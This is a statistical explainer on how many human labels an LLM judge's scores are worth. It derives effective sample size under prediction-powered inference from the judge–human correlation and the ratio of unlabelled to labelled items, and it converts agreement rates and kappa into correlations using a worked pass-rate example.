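# How many human labels an automatic grader is worth: effective sample size as a function of judge–human agreement

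## What it means for an automatic grader to be worth human labels

An automatic grader, or judge, is a model or metric that scores a language model's outputs in place of a human. Most judges today are language models. They receive a question, an answer and grading instructions, and return a verdict (pass or fail) or a score on a scale. Developers use them because human grading is slow and costly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) puts the cost of an expert review of one AI agent run at several dollars in healthcare, law and finance, and the cost of one judge call at cents.

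Judges make mistakes, so a judge score carries less information than a human label. The effective sample size measures how much less. It is the number of human labels that, used alone, would give an estimate as precise as one that combines a few human labels with many judge scores.

In the example used from here on, a team wants to know a model's pass rate, the share of its outputs that a competent human grader would accept. A judge has scored 5,000 outputs, and humans have labelled 200 of them, which the team picked at random. The calibration set is the n = 200 outputs with both a human label and a judge score. The other N = 4,800 have only a judge score. The unlabelled-to-labelled ratio k is N/n, here 24.

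### What 200 human labels buy

Suppose the humans pass 120 of the 200 outputs. The sample mean, 60%, is the natural estimate of the pass rate, but another random 200 would have given a slightly different figure. To quantify this variation, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. The goal is to estimate that population's pass rate.

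If single labels have variance σ², the mean of n independent labels has variance σ²/n. For pass/fail labels, σ² is the pass rate times the fail rate, here 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the variance of the mean is 0.24/200 = 0.0012. Its square root is the standard error, about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 60% estimate, from 53.2% to 66.8%. If the team repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true pass rate.

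The interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. With 5,000 human labels, the margin would shrink from 6.8 points to 1.4, which is the precision people hope to get cheaply from a judge.

The arithmetic assumes that items are independent and that the sample is large enough for the normal approximation behind the 1.96. On a reading-comprehension benchmark where many questions share a passage, and so are not independent, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on the normal approximation are usually too narrow below a few hundred items. Two hundred labels is near that limit, so the intervals in this example are approximate.

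### Why 5,000 judge scores do not count as 5,000 labels

The tempting shortcut is to average the judge's verdicts and report the result with the error bar that 5,000 labels would deserve. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a common version of it in published research: the researchers check the judge against a small human sample, report good agreement, and then run their statistics on the judge scores as if humans had given them. (Tests run this way can produce many false positives.)

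Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so that it passes 90% of the outputs that deserve to pass and fails 70% of those that deserve to fail. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same error rates as an illustration, and their formula gives the raw pass rate to expect from such a judge:

expected raw pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + true fail rate × (1 − specificity)

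Suppose the true pass rate is 60%, and the judge passes 90% of the outputs that should pass and 30% of those that should fail. Its expected pass rate is then 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66. It wrongly fails 6% of all outputs and wrongly passes 12%, so it overestimates the pass rate by 6 points on average, and scoring more outputs doesn't reduce this bias.

| Outputs judged | Expected raw pass rate | 95% margin | Typical interval (truth: 60%) |
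|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66% | ±6.6 points | 59.4% to 72.6% |
| 1,000 | 66% | ±2.9 points | 63.1% to 68.9% |
| 5,000 | 66% | ±1.3 points | 64.7% to 67.3% |
| 100,000 | 66% | ±0.3 points | 65.7% to 66.3% |

Judging more items reduces random error, which variance measures, but not systematic error, or bias. If the judge is biased, the confidence interval therefore narrows around the wrong value.

Mean squared error, a standard measure of total inaccuracy, is the squared bias plus the variance. For the raw average of 5,000 judge scores, it is 0.06² + 0.2244/5,000, or about 0.0036. About 66 human labels alone would give the same error, since 0.24/66 is also about 0.0036. An unlimited supply of judge scores would be worth only about 67 labels. The team already has 200 human labels, so the raw average of the judge scores is a worse estimate than the average of those labels.

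The team also can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed 6 points, because the bias changes with the model under evaluation. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel at a true pass rate of 75%. The judge overstates pass rates below that and understates those above it. A model with a true pass rate of 60% gets 66% and one at 80% gets 78%, so a real gap of 20 points looks like 12. Judge errors can also distort rankings. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ranked the ten leading models of July 2024 on the knowledge test MMLU, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the questions, and the resulting order differed strongly from the true one.

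A judge can also underestimate the rate it measures. *Standard annotation budget*, a worked example in the documentation for Martinon and colleagues' GLIDE software library, simulates a system that hallucinates in 10% of its outputs. Using only the judge's labels on 1,000 outputs gives an estimate of 5.5%, with an interval from 4.6% to 6.5%. Using 100 human labels gives 7.5%, with an interval from 3.8% to 11.2%, which is almost four times as wide but contains the true rate.

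### Removing the bias with a calibration set

On the calibration set of 200 labelled outputs, the humans passed 120 and the judge passed 132, so the judge's pass rate was 6 percentage points too high. Since the team chose these outputs at random, its best guess is that the judge's pass rate is also about 6 points too high on the other 4,800. The judge passed 3,216 of those, or 67%. Subtracting 6 points gives a corrected estimate of 61%.

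This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out for any machine-learning prediction. If y is a human label and f the judge's score for the same item, the basic estimator is:

PPI estimate = (average of f over the N unlabelled items) + (average of y − f over the n calibration items)

The first average is precise but biased, and the second estimates and cancels that bias. For a plain average, the idea predates its current name, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator.

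The correction is valid even with a poor judge, provided that the calibration items come from the same population as the rest and the judge was fixed without reference to them. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until its grades match the 200 human labels, the judge's error will be smaller on those 200 items than on the other 4,800, and the correction will be too small.

The two averages come from separate items, so their variances add:

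variance of the PPI estimate = (variance of f)/N + (variance of y − f)/n

In the example, the judge wrongly failed 12 calibration outputs and wrongly passed 24. The difference y − f is therefore +1 on 6% of items, −1 on 12% and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.1764. The total variance is 0.2211/4,800 + 0.1764/200 = 0.00093, so the standard error is 3.05 points, compared with 3.46 for the human labels alone. The 95% interval runs from 55.0% to 67.0%.

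That is a modest improvement for 4,800 extra judgements. About 95% of the remaining variance comes from the second term, the uncertainty about the judge's average error, which the team has measured on only 200 items. Having the judge score another 100,000 outputs would therefore barely reduce the variance.

Basic PPI can even do harm. If y − f varies more from item to item than y itself does, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this through a tuning weight λ on the judge scores:

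PPI++ estimate = (average of y over the n calibration items) + λ × (average of f over the N unlabelled items − average of f over the n calibration items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives basic PPI. PPI++ uses the data to estimate the λ that minimizes the variance, so in large samples its estimate is never less precise than the human-only estimate.

### Effective sample size and gain

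The gain is the variance of the human-only estimate divided by the variance of the combined estimate. The effective sample size, n_eff, is n times the gain. For the team's basic PPI estimate, the gain is 0.0012/0.00093, or 1.29, and n_eff is about 259. The 4,800 extra judge scores therefore reduce the variance as much as about 59 more human labels would.

Authors use several names for these quantities. Dorner and colleagues call the gain the sample efficiency factor. Arawjo counts "effective human labels", measured in simulations as the number of human labels that would give a statistical test the same power, or chance of detecting a real difference. Symbols also vary, so a formula copied from one paper into another's notation can be badly wrong. Arawjo uses N for all judged items, 5,000 in the example, while Angelopoulos and colleagues and Dorner and colleagues use it for only the 4,800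 without human labels. Lee and colleagues use n for the size of the judged test set and m for the size of the calibration set.

Many papers don't state the gain, but most report enough to calculate it. Variance is the square of the standard error, and an interval's width is proportional to the standard error, so the gain is the squared ratio of the two standard errors or the two widths. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the quality of a product-search ranking from 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 queries scored by Claude 3 Sonnet. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, a reduction of 21%. The squared ratio is about 1.6, so the estimate was as precise as one from about 48 human-labelled queries alone.

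| What a paper reports | Gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error or interval width smaller by a fraction x | 1/(1 − x)² | 21% smaller: 1.6 |
| Variance smaller by a fraction v | 1/(1 − v) | 38% smaller: 1.6 |
| Same precision with a fraction s fewer human labels | 1/(1 − s) | 38% fewer: 1.6 |

The three rows describe the same result, though a paper may report only the most flattering percentage. Both intervals in a comparison must use the same confidence level and the same number of human labels.

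Both intervals must also be valid. Martinon and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 568 recorded agent conversations from R-Judge, a safety benchmark with expert labels. The experts found a risk in 52.5% of the conversations and the judge in about 65.5%. With 100 expert labels alone, the 90% interval was 0.164 wide on average. PPI++ cut this to 0.137, for a gain of (0.164/0.137)², or 1.43, so the 100 labels were worth 143. The interval for the judge's raw average was only 0.066 wide. By the same calculation, the 100 labels would appear to be worth more than 600, but that interval is centered around 65.5% and lies well above the true rate.

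### Agreement rate, kappa and correlation

Developers usually report one of three measures of how well a judge matches human labels. All three are calculated from the same table of judge and human verdicts, but they can differ widely for the same judge.

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. In the team's calibration set, it is (108 + 56)/200, or 82%.

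| The running example | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 108 | 12 |
| Human: fail | 24 | 56 |

An agreement rate gives little information about bias. Dorner and colleagues prove that the pass rate from a judge with agreement rate r can still be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, as long as neither the true pass rate nor the true fail rate exceeds r. At 82% agreement, the team's judge could have overstated or understated the pass rate by as much as 18 points, depending on how its 36 errors split between false passes and false fails.

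Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects the agreement rate for matches expected by chance. If the judge and human gave their verdicts independently, each keeping their own pass rate, their expected agreement rate p_e would be the product of their pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. With p_o as the observed agreement rate, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). In the running example, p_e is 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 0.532, and κ is 0.62.

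| A judge with no information | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 162 | 18 |
| Human: fail | 18 | 2 |

Agreement is again 82%, but this judge passes 90% of the good outputs and 90% of the bad ones, so its verdict provides no information about the human's. Chance agreement is also 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so κ is zero.

The Pearson correlation (ρ) measures how closely judge scores and human labels rise and fall together across items. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. With pass coded as 1 and fail as 0, the covariance is the share of items that both the judge and the human pass, minus the product of their pass rates. In the running example, this is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.144. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.490 and 0.474, gives ρ = 0.62. This is close to κ because the judge and human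 have similar pass rates, and the two measures would differ more if the judge were more lenient.

| A lenient judge | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 120 | 0 |
| Human: fail | 36 | 44 |

Agreement is again 82%, but every error is now a wrongly passed output, so the judge's pass rate is 18 percentage points too high. Kappa falls to 0.59, while ρ rises to 0.65. Correlation measures relative agreement, as Arawjo points out, and can miss a systematic bias entirely. If human graders gave no essay the top score on a five-point scale, a judge that scored every essay exactly one point higher than they did would have a correlation of 1 with them and an agreement rate of zero.

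## The formula linking correlation and the number of judged items to effective sample size

PPI removes a constant judge error, such as an extra point on every essay, but not errors that vary unpredictably from item to item. The number of human labels the judge is worth therefore depends on the correlation ρ, which constant errors do not affect, as well as on the number of judged items.

### The variance of the weighted estimate

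The PPI++ estimate is the average human label plus λ times the difference between the judge's average on the unlabelled items and its average on the calibration set.

In the running example, the judge passed 66% of the 200 calibration outputs and 67% of the other 4,800. The same judge graded both sets, so the calibration outputs were probably slightly worse than the rest by chance. The human pass rate of 60% is then probably a little too low, and λ sets how much of the 1-point gap to add to it. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased because the two judge averages have the same expected value.

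To find the variance, start with the average human label, which contributes Var(y)/n. The gap between the judge's two averages contributes λ² × Var(f) × (1/n + 1/N), since the averages come from separate items and their variances add. But the human average and the judge's calibration average come from the same n outputs, so they tend to be too high or too low together. Subtracting one cancels part of the error in the other, which lowers the variance by 2λ × Cov(y, f)/n. In total:

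variance = Var(y)/n + λ² × Var(f) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(y, f)/n

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, build their sample-size calculations on the same expression.

### The best weight

As λ rises from zero, the saving in the last term grows in proportion to λ, while the noise in the middle term grows with its square. Beyond some point, more weight on the judge does harm. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives that point:

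2λ × Var(f) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2 × Cov(y, f)/n = 0

λ* = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

The ratio Cov(y, f)/Var(f) is the slope of a regression line that predicts human labels from judge scores. For pass/fail verdicts, the slope is the human pass rate among outputs the judge passed minus the human pass rate among outputs it failed. Humans passed 108 of the 132 calibration outputs that the judge passed (81.8%) and 12 of the 68 that it failed (17.6%), so the slope is 0.642. If the judge's pass rate is 1 percentage point higher in one group of outputs than in another, the human pass rate is likely to be about 0.64 points higher.

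The factor 1 + n/N reduces the weight slightly because the judge's average on the unlabelled items is itself only an estimate. Here it is 1 + 200/4,800, or 1.042, so λ* is 0.616. The tuned estimate is 60% + 0.616 × 1 point, or 60.6%. (*PPI++* estimates Var(f) from all 5,000 judged outputs instead of the 200 used here. That gives a weight of about 0.625 and the same pass rate after rounding.)

λ* can also be negative. If a judge tends to give low scores to outputs that humans rate highly, its scores are as useful as those of a judge with an equally strong positive correlation. *PPI++* notes that, for averages, λ needs no restriction to values between 0 and 1.

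### From the variance to the effective sample size

Substituting λ* into the variance gives:

variance = Var(y)/n − (Cov(y, f)²/Var(f)) × N/(n × (n + N))

Since ρ² is Cov(y, f)² divided by the product of the two variances, Cov(y, f)²/Var(f) equals ρ² × Var(y). Therefore:

variance = (Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

Setting this equal to Var(y)/n_eff, the variance from n_eff human labels alone, gives the effective sample size:

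**n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)) = n / (1 − ρ² × k/(1 + k))**

Var(y) cancels out, so the formula is the same for pass rates and for scores on a five-point scale. The units of the judge's scores don't matter either. If the team recorded the judge's verdicts as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, λ* would be ten times smaller and n_eff would stay the same.

For the team's judge, ρ is 0.62 and ρ² is 0.385. With k = 24, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.385 × 0.96), or 1.59, and n_eff is about 317. The standard error falls to 2.75 points and the 95% interval runs from 55.2% to 66.0%. Basic PPI gave an n_eff of 259, so tuning the weight raises the judge's contribution from about 59 labels to about 117 without any new data.

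A simulation by Martinon and colleagues provides a check on the formula. They generated 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items with a judge–human correlation of 0.9, and applied a related correction that computes its intervals by resampling the data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the effective sample size was about 1,100. The formula gives 1,087, with k = 2 and ρ² = 0.81. At a correlation of 0.1, the simulation gave about 500 and the formula gives 503.

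The formula holds for large samples, and estimating λ from a small calibration set reduces the gain. The formula also assumes that humans label a random selection of independent items, and that ρ is the correlation on the outputs being evaluated, not another model's.

### The same formula with total items

Some sources count all judged items together. If T stands for that total, n + N, then N/(n + N) is 1 − n/T, and the formula rearranges to:

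1/n_eff = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/T

The rearranged formula splits the variance in human labels into two shares. Judge scores can predict a share ρ², which the team averages over all T items. The remaining share, 1 − ρ², is averaged over only the n items that humans labelled. In the running example, the unpredictable share contributes 0.615/200 = 0.003075 and the predictable share contributes 0.385/5,000 = 0.000077. They sum to 0.00315, and the reciprocal is again 317 labels. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the share that the judge can't predict.

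Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses N for the total and π for the share of items that humans review. In her notation:

Var(y)/n_eff = (1/N) × (Var(y) + ((1 − π)/π) × Var(y) × (1 − ρ²))

Replacing π with n/N and dividing by Var(y) gives the rearranged formula, with her N in place of T. One of her examples has 100 human ratings, 400 judged items in total and ρ² = 0.7. Only 300 of the items lack a human rating, so k is 3 and n_eff is 211. Mistaking all 400 for unlabelled items would give k = 4 and an n_eff of 227.

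The best weight also depends on the convention. The gap between the judge's average on all T items and its average on the calibration set is N/(n + N) times the gap used by PPI++. The best weight for an estimator that uses the total pool is therefore the regression slope itself, without the 1 + n/N factor. In the example, the judge passed 66.96% of all 5,000 outputs. The gap is 0.96 points, and multiplying it by the slope of 0.642 gives the same adjustment of 0.62 points.

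The formula also holds if the team wants the pass rate of only these 5,000 outputs, rather than of a wider population. Labelling all 5,000 would then leave no sampling error, so every variance needs a finite-population correction, which *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) sets out. With that correction, the ratio of the human-only variance to the tuned variance is 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.63, whatever the value of k. But matching the tuned estimate's precision with human labels alone would still take 317 labels, because the same correction applies to them.

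### How the gain depends on the judge and on the number of items

This table shows the gain with the best weight. The last row is a perfect judge.

| ρ² | ρ | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
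| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.50 | 7.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 21 | no limit |

However many items the judge scores, the gain stays below 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ² = 0.5, unlimited judge scores can at most double the effective sample size, because they explain only half of the variance in the human labels and the rest can be measured only on the calibration set. Because the correlation is squared, even a fairly high ρ can produce a small gain. The limit is 1.10 at ρ = 0.3, 1.33 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.96 at ρ = 0.7, and a tenfold gain requires a ρ of about 0.95. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail scores no unbiased estimator based on the same data can beat this limit.

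The number of judged items also limits the gain, to at most 1 + k. Only a perfect judge reaches this limit, because each of its scores is as good as a human label and n_eff is therefore n + N. With one unlabelled item per labelled item (k = 1), a judge with ρ² = 0.9 gives a gain of 1.82, close to the maximum of 2. With enough unlabelled items, the same judge's gain could approach 10.

Good judges therefore justify much larger pools than weak ones do. A judge with ρ² = 0.2 gets to 90% of its maximum gain when k is only 1.25. The required k is 8 at ρ² = 0.5, 20 at 0.7 and 80 at 0.9. The team's own judge, with ρ² = 0.385, could never make 200 human labels worth more than 325:

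| Unlabelled outputs judged | k | n_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 248 |
| 800 | 4 | 289 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 308 |
| 4,800 | 24 | 317 |
| unlimited | ∞ | 325 |

The first 200 extra judge scores add about 48 effective labels, but going from 2,000 to 4,800 adds only 9. To gain many more, the team would need a better judge or more human labels.

For large pools of judged items, Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about ρ² × 100%. At ρ² = 0.5, half as many labels give the same precision.

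They also warn against confusing ρ² with the R² that many software packages report, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by Var(y) and can't exceed ρ². The team's judge is wrong on 18% of the calibration outputs, so its mean squared error is 0.18 and its R² is 1 − 0.18/0.24, or 0.25, compared with a ρ² of 0.385. Using 0.25 in the formula would give a gain of 1.32 instead of 1.59. This error is on the safe side because the team would collect more human labels than it needs.

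### When an untuned weight does harm

Basic PPI fixes λ at 1. The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ*. It equals the human-only variance at λ = 0 and, by symmetry, at λ = 2λ*. Basic PPI is therefore less precise than the human labels alone whenever λ* is below 0.5.

If the judge scores and human labels have equal variances and there are many unlabelled items, λ* equals ρ. The untuned estimate has a higher variance than the human labels alone when ρ is below 0.5. The table shows the effective sample size of 200 human labels under these assumptions.

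| ρ | n_eff with λ = 1 | n_eff with λ = λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

With a correlation of 0.3, basic PPI reduces the effective sample size from 200 labels to 143. The loss from not tuning is small only for very good judges.

The break-even correlation is higher when there are fewer unlabelled items. With equal variances it is (1 + 1/k)/2, which is 0.55 at k = 10 and 0.625 at k = 4. At k = 1 it is 1, so basic PPI can't improve on the human labels with any judge. If the judge is perfect, the correction is zero and the estimate is the average of the N judge scores, which is no more precise than the average of the n human labels when N = n. The best weight for a perfect judge at N = n is 0.5, which averages all 2n items and doubles the effective sample size.

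Judge scores that vary more than the human labels also raise the threshold. In a simulation in *PPI++* with 10,000 unlabelled items, the true labels followed a normal distribution with variance 1, and the predictions were the labels plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. At the middle noise level, the correlation is 0.71, well above 0.5. But the predictions have twice the variance of the labels, so λ* is only about 0.5 and the formula gives an untuned gain of about 1. The tuned gain should be close to 2 when the calibration set is small compared with the pool. This matches the simulation, where the tuned intervals were much narrower than both the untuned and the human-only ones. At the highest noise level, the formula gives an untuned gain of about 0.25 and a tuned gain of at most 1.25, and the tuned intervals were indeed close to the human-only ones.

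The team's judge has a λ* of 0.616, so basic PPI helps a little. A slightly weaker judge would have made the estimate worse.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators often care more about the difference between two models' pass rates on the same questions than about either pass rate alone. The formula still applies if y is the difference between the two human labels on each question and f is the difference between the two judge scores. Chen and colleagues point out that the correlation between these differences can be much higher or lower than the judge's correlation on either model alone. A judge with a high ρ on each model may therefore be worth few labels in a comparison.

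Each model also needs its own correction. Mozer shows that if an analyst estimates one average judge error from all the labelled data and subtracts it from both groups, the correction cancels out when the groups are compared. The remaining bias equals the difference between the judge's average errors on the two groups, and more labels don't reduce it. If the judge's errors shrink a 20-point gap between two models to 12 points, as in the earlier example, a shared correction leaves it at 12.

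### Origins in survey sampling and simulation

Survey statisticians worked out this result for double sampling, or two-phase sampling, in which researchers take a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a small random part of it. For example, an ecologist might estimate the weight of grass by eye on hundreds of plots, then cut and weigh it on a few dozen of them. Jerzy Neyman published a theory of double sampling in 1938.

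A regression estimator for double sampling adjusts the average of the expensive measurements by the regression slope times the gap between two averages of the cheap measurements, one over all items and one over the items that also have expensive measurements. This is the total-items version of the PPI++ estimate, and its standard large-sample variance is Var(y) × ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/T). Clason and Southward's *A Comparison of Double Sampling Regression Estimators* compared the version in William Cochran's 1977 textbook with two alternatives. Its simulations suggested that one alternative, which modelled measurement error explicitly, worked poorly when the slope was far from 1.

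In computer simulation, this method is called a control variate. To estimate the mean of one quantity, the analyst also records a correlated quantity whose mean is already known, and uses the error in its sample mean to correct the estimate of the first. With the best weight on the correction, this multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². The true mean of the judge scores, however, is unknown and has to be estimated from N further items, so the formula contains the factor k/(1 + k). As k grows, this factor approaches 1 and the formula becomes the one for an ordinary control variate. *PPI++* describes PPI's correction term as "an analog of a control variate".

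In 2018, before the approach was called PPI, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used human ratings to correct automatic text metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. Dorner and colleagues consider their method essentially equivalent to PPI. It improved data efficiency by only about 10%. With many unlabelled items, that gain corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3, so the metrics of the time correlated too weakly with human ratings to replace many of them.

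The 2023 PPI paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the correction to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and allowed predictions from any model trained on separate data. *PPI++*, from later that year, added the tuning weight λ and a faster way to compute intervals for these quantities. Mozer matches basic PPI term by term to the difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, and PPI++ to the generalized regression estimator, with λ as the regression slope. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) uses the same correspondence.

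Mozer argues that the PPI literature doesn't fully acknowledge this history. She is right that the estimator was not new for a plain average such as a pass rate, but her criticism is a little harsh on the original paper, which names the difference estimator and describes its results as a generalization of survey methods.

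## Turning agreement rates and kappa into a correlation

The gain depends on ρ², but papers that validate a judge usually report an agreement rate or Cohen's kappa. A table of pass/fail verdicts has three free numbers, such as the true pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Together these determine ρ², but a single figure like 90% agreement is not enough to calculate it.

### The formula for pass/fail verdicts

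Let p be the true pass rate and q the judge's expected pass rate, which is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity), as in the first section. Let J stand for sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Then:

**ρ² = p(1 − p) × J² / (q(1 − q))**

The judge and the human both pass a share p × sensitivity of the outputs, so the covariance of their labels is p × (sensitivity − q), which simplifies to p(1 − p) × J. Squaring this and dividing by the product of the two variances, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), gives the formula for the squared correlation. Dorner et al. and Chen et al. give equivalent versions.

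The team's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.66, ρ² is 0.24 × 0.36/0.2244, or 0.385, as before.

Sensitivity here refers to good outputs, because a pass is the positive result. If a failure is the positive result, sensitivity and specificity swap. Some papers report the phi coefficient or the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. Both equal the Pearson correlation for a two-by-two table, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) explains, so a reader only needs to square them.

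### How the pass rate changes the gain

A judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 agrees with humans on 90% of outputs at any pass rate. Its value still varies a great deal:

| True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | ρ² | Maximum gain, best weight | Maximum gain, weight fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.64 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
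| 98% | 88.4% | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

To see why, take 1,000 outputs at a pass rate of 98%. Twenty are failures, and the judge catches 18 of them. It also fails 98 of the 980 good outputs. Humans would pass 84.5% of the 116 outputs the judge fails and 99.8% of those it passes, so the expected human label differs by only 0.153 between the two verdicts. This difference is the regression slope from the previous section, and multiplying it by J always gives ρ², which here is 0.153 × 0.8, or about 0.12.

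The last column shows the results without tuning. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of basic PPI in terms of the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity, where the variance of y − f is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias. At a pass rate of 98%, the variance of y − f is 0.10 − 0.096², or 0.091, more than four times the variance of the human labels. Even with unlimited judge scores, basic PPI would reduce 200 human labels to the equivalent of 43.

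Many evaluations test for rare failures, such as harmful answers from a model that is mostly safe. When failures are rare and the judge's error rates stay fixed, halving the failure rate roughly halves ρ². For the judge in the table, ρ² falls from 0.12 at a failure rate of 2% to 0.07 at 1%.

When failures are rare, a judge mainly needs to avoid false alarms. Suppose 98% of outputs pass and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, which gives a ρ² of 0.12. Raising specificity to 0.99, so that the judge catches 99% of failures, lifts ρ² only to 0.15. Raising sensitivity to 0.99 instead, so that it fails only 1% of good outputs, lifts ρ² to 0.57 and the maximum gain to 2.3.

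Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, doesn't show this difference. Suppose one judge passes every good output and catches 80% of failures, while another catches every failure but fails 20% of good outputs. Both have a balanced accuracy of 90%. At a pass rate of 98%, ρ² is just under 0.80 for the first judge and 0.07 for the second. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 for any judge that does better than chance. That limit is 0.80 for both judges, and the first nearly reaches it.

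Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they planned a study of how often skin images show melanoma, where the rate was 1.8%. Their best classifier gave a random melanoma image a higher score than a random benign image about 83% of the time. But ρ² was below 0.05, and 10,000 unlabelled images reduced the expert labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

A validation set with an artificial mix of outputs can therefore mislead. If a developer tests the judge from the table on equal numbers of good and bad outputs, ρ² will be 0.64. If the judge then scores a model that fails 2% of the time, ρ² will be 0.12, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The developer should put the sensitivity, specificity and expected pass rate into the formula rather than reuse the correlation from the validation set.

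### Ninety percent agreement with no correlation

The uninformative judge in the first section agreed with humans on 82% of outputs. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can be unbiased and uncorrelated with human labels at any agreement rate of at least 50% but less than 100%.

Suppose the judge and the human each pass a share p of outputs, independently of each other. They agree when both pass or both fail, so the agreement rate r is p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives:

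p = (1 + √(2r − 1))/2

For r = 0.90, p is 0.947. Out of 1,000 outputs, the verdicts would look like this:

| Independent verdicts | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 897 | 50 |
| Human: fail | 50 | 3 |

The judge's scores add no information even though its pass rate is exactly right, because the evaluators don't know that its bias is zero. They have to estimate the bias from the calibration set, which is as hard as estimating the pass rate directly. The best weight on the judge is therefore zero, and the gain is 1. Basic PPI would halve the effective sample size, because y − f has a variance of 0.10, twice the human labels' variance of 0.05.

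At 99% agreement, the same thing happens when both pass 99.5% of outputs.

### When kappa equals the correlation

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so it is a much better guide to the gain than the raw agreement rate. For pass/fail verdicts, kappa is closely related to ρ.

The agreement rate is 1 − p − q + 2 × (share that both pass). The chance agreement rate p_e is 1 − p − q + 2pq. Subtracting one from the other leaves twice the covariance, so:

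κ = 2 × Cov(y, f) / (1 − p_e)

The denominator, 1 − p_e, equals p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If the judge and human have the same pass rate, then q = p and the denominator is 2p(1 − p). Kappa is then Cov(y, f)/(p(1 − p)), which is exactly ρ because both variances are also p(1 − p).

When the pass rates differ, kappa is closer to zero than ρ. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so 1 − p_e is at least 2√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), with equality only when p = q. Sahu and Demirtas (2024), in *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data*, give the general conversion:

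κ = ρ × 2√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) / (1 − p_e)

(One line of their paper omits the 2 from this factor, though their proof includes it.)

For the team's judge, with pass rates of 60% and 66%, the factor is 0.99. For the lenient judge in the first section, which passed 78%, it is 0.91. For the 90%-accurate judge at a true pass rate of 98%, it is only 0.68, so κ is 0.24 while ρ is 0.35.

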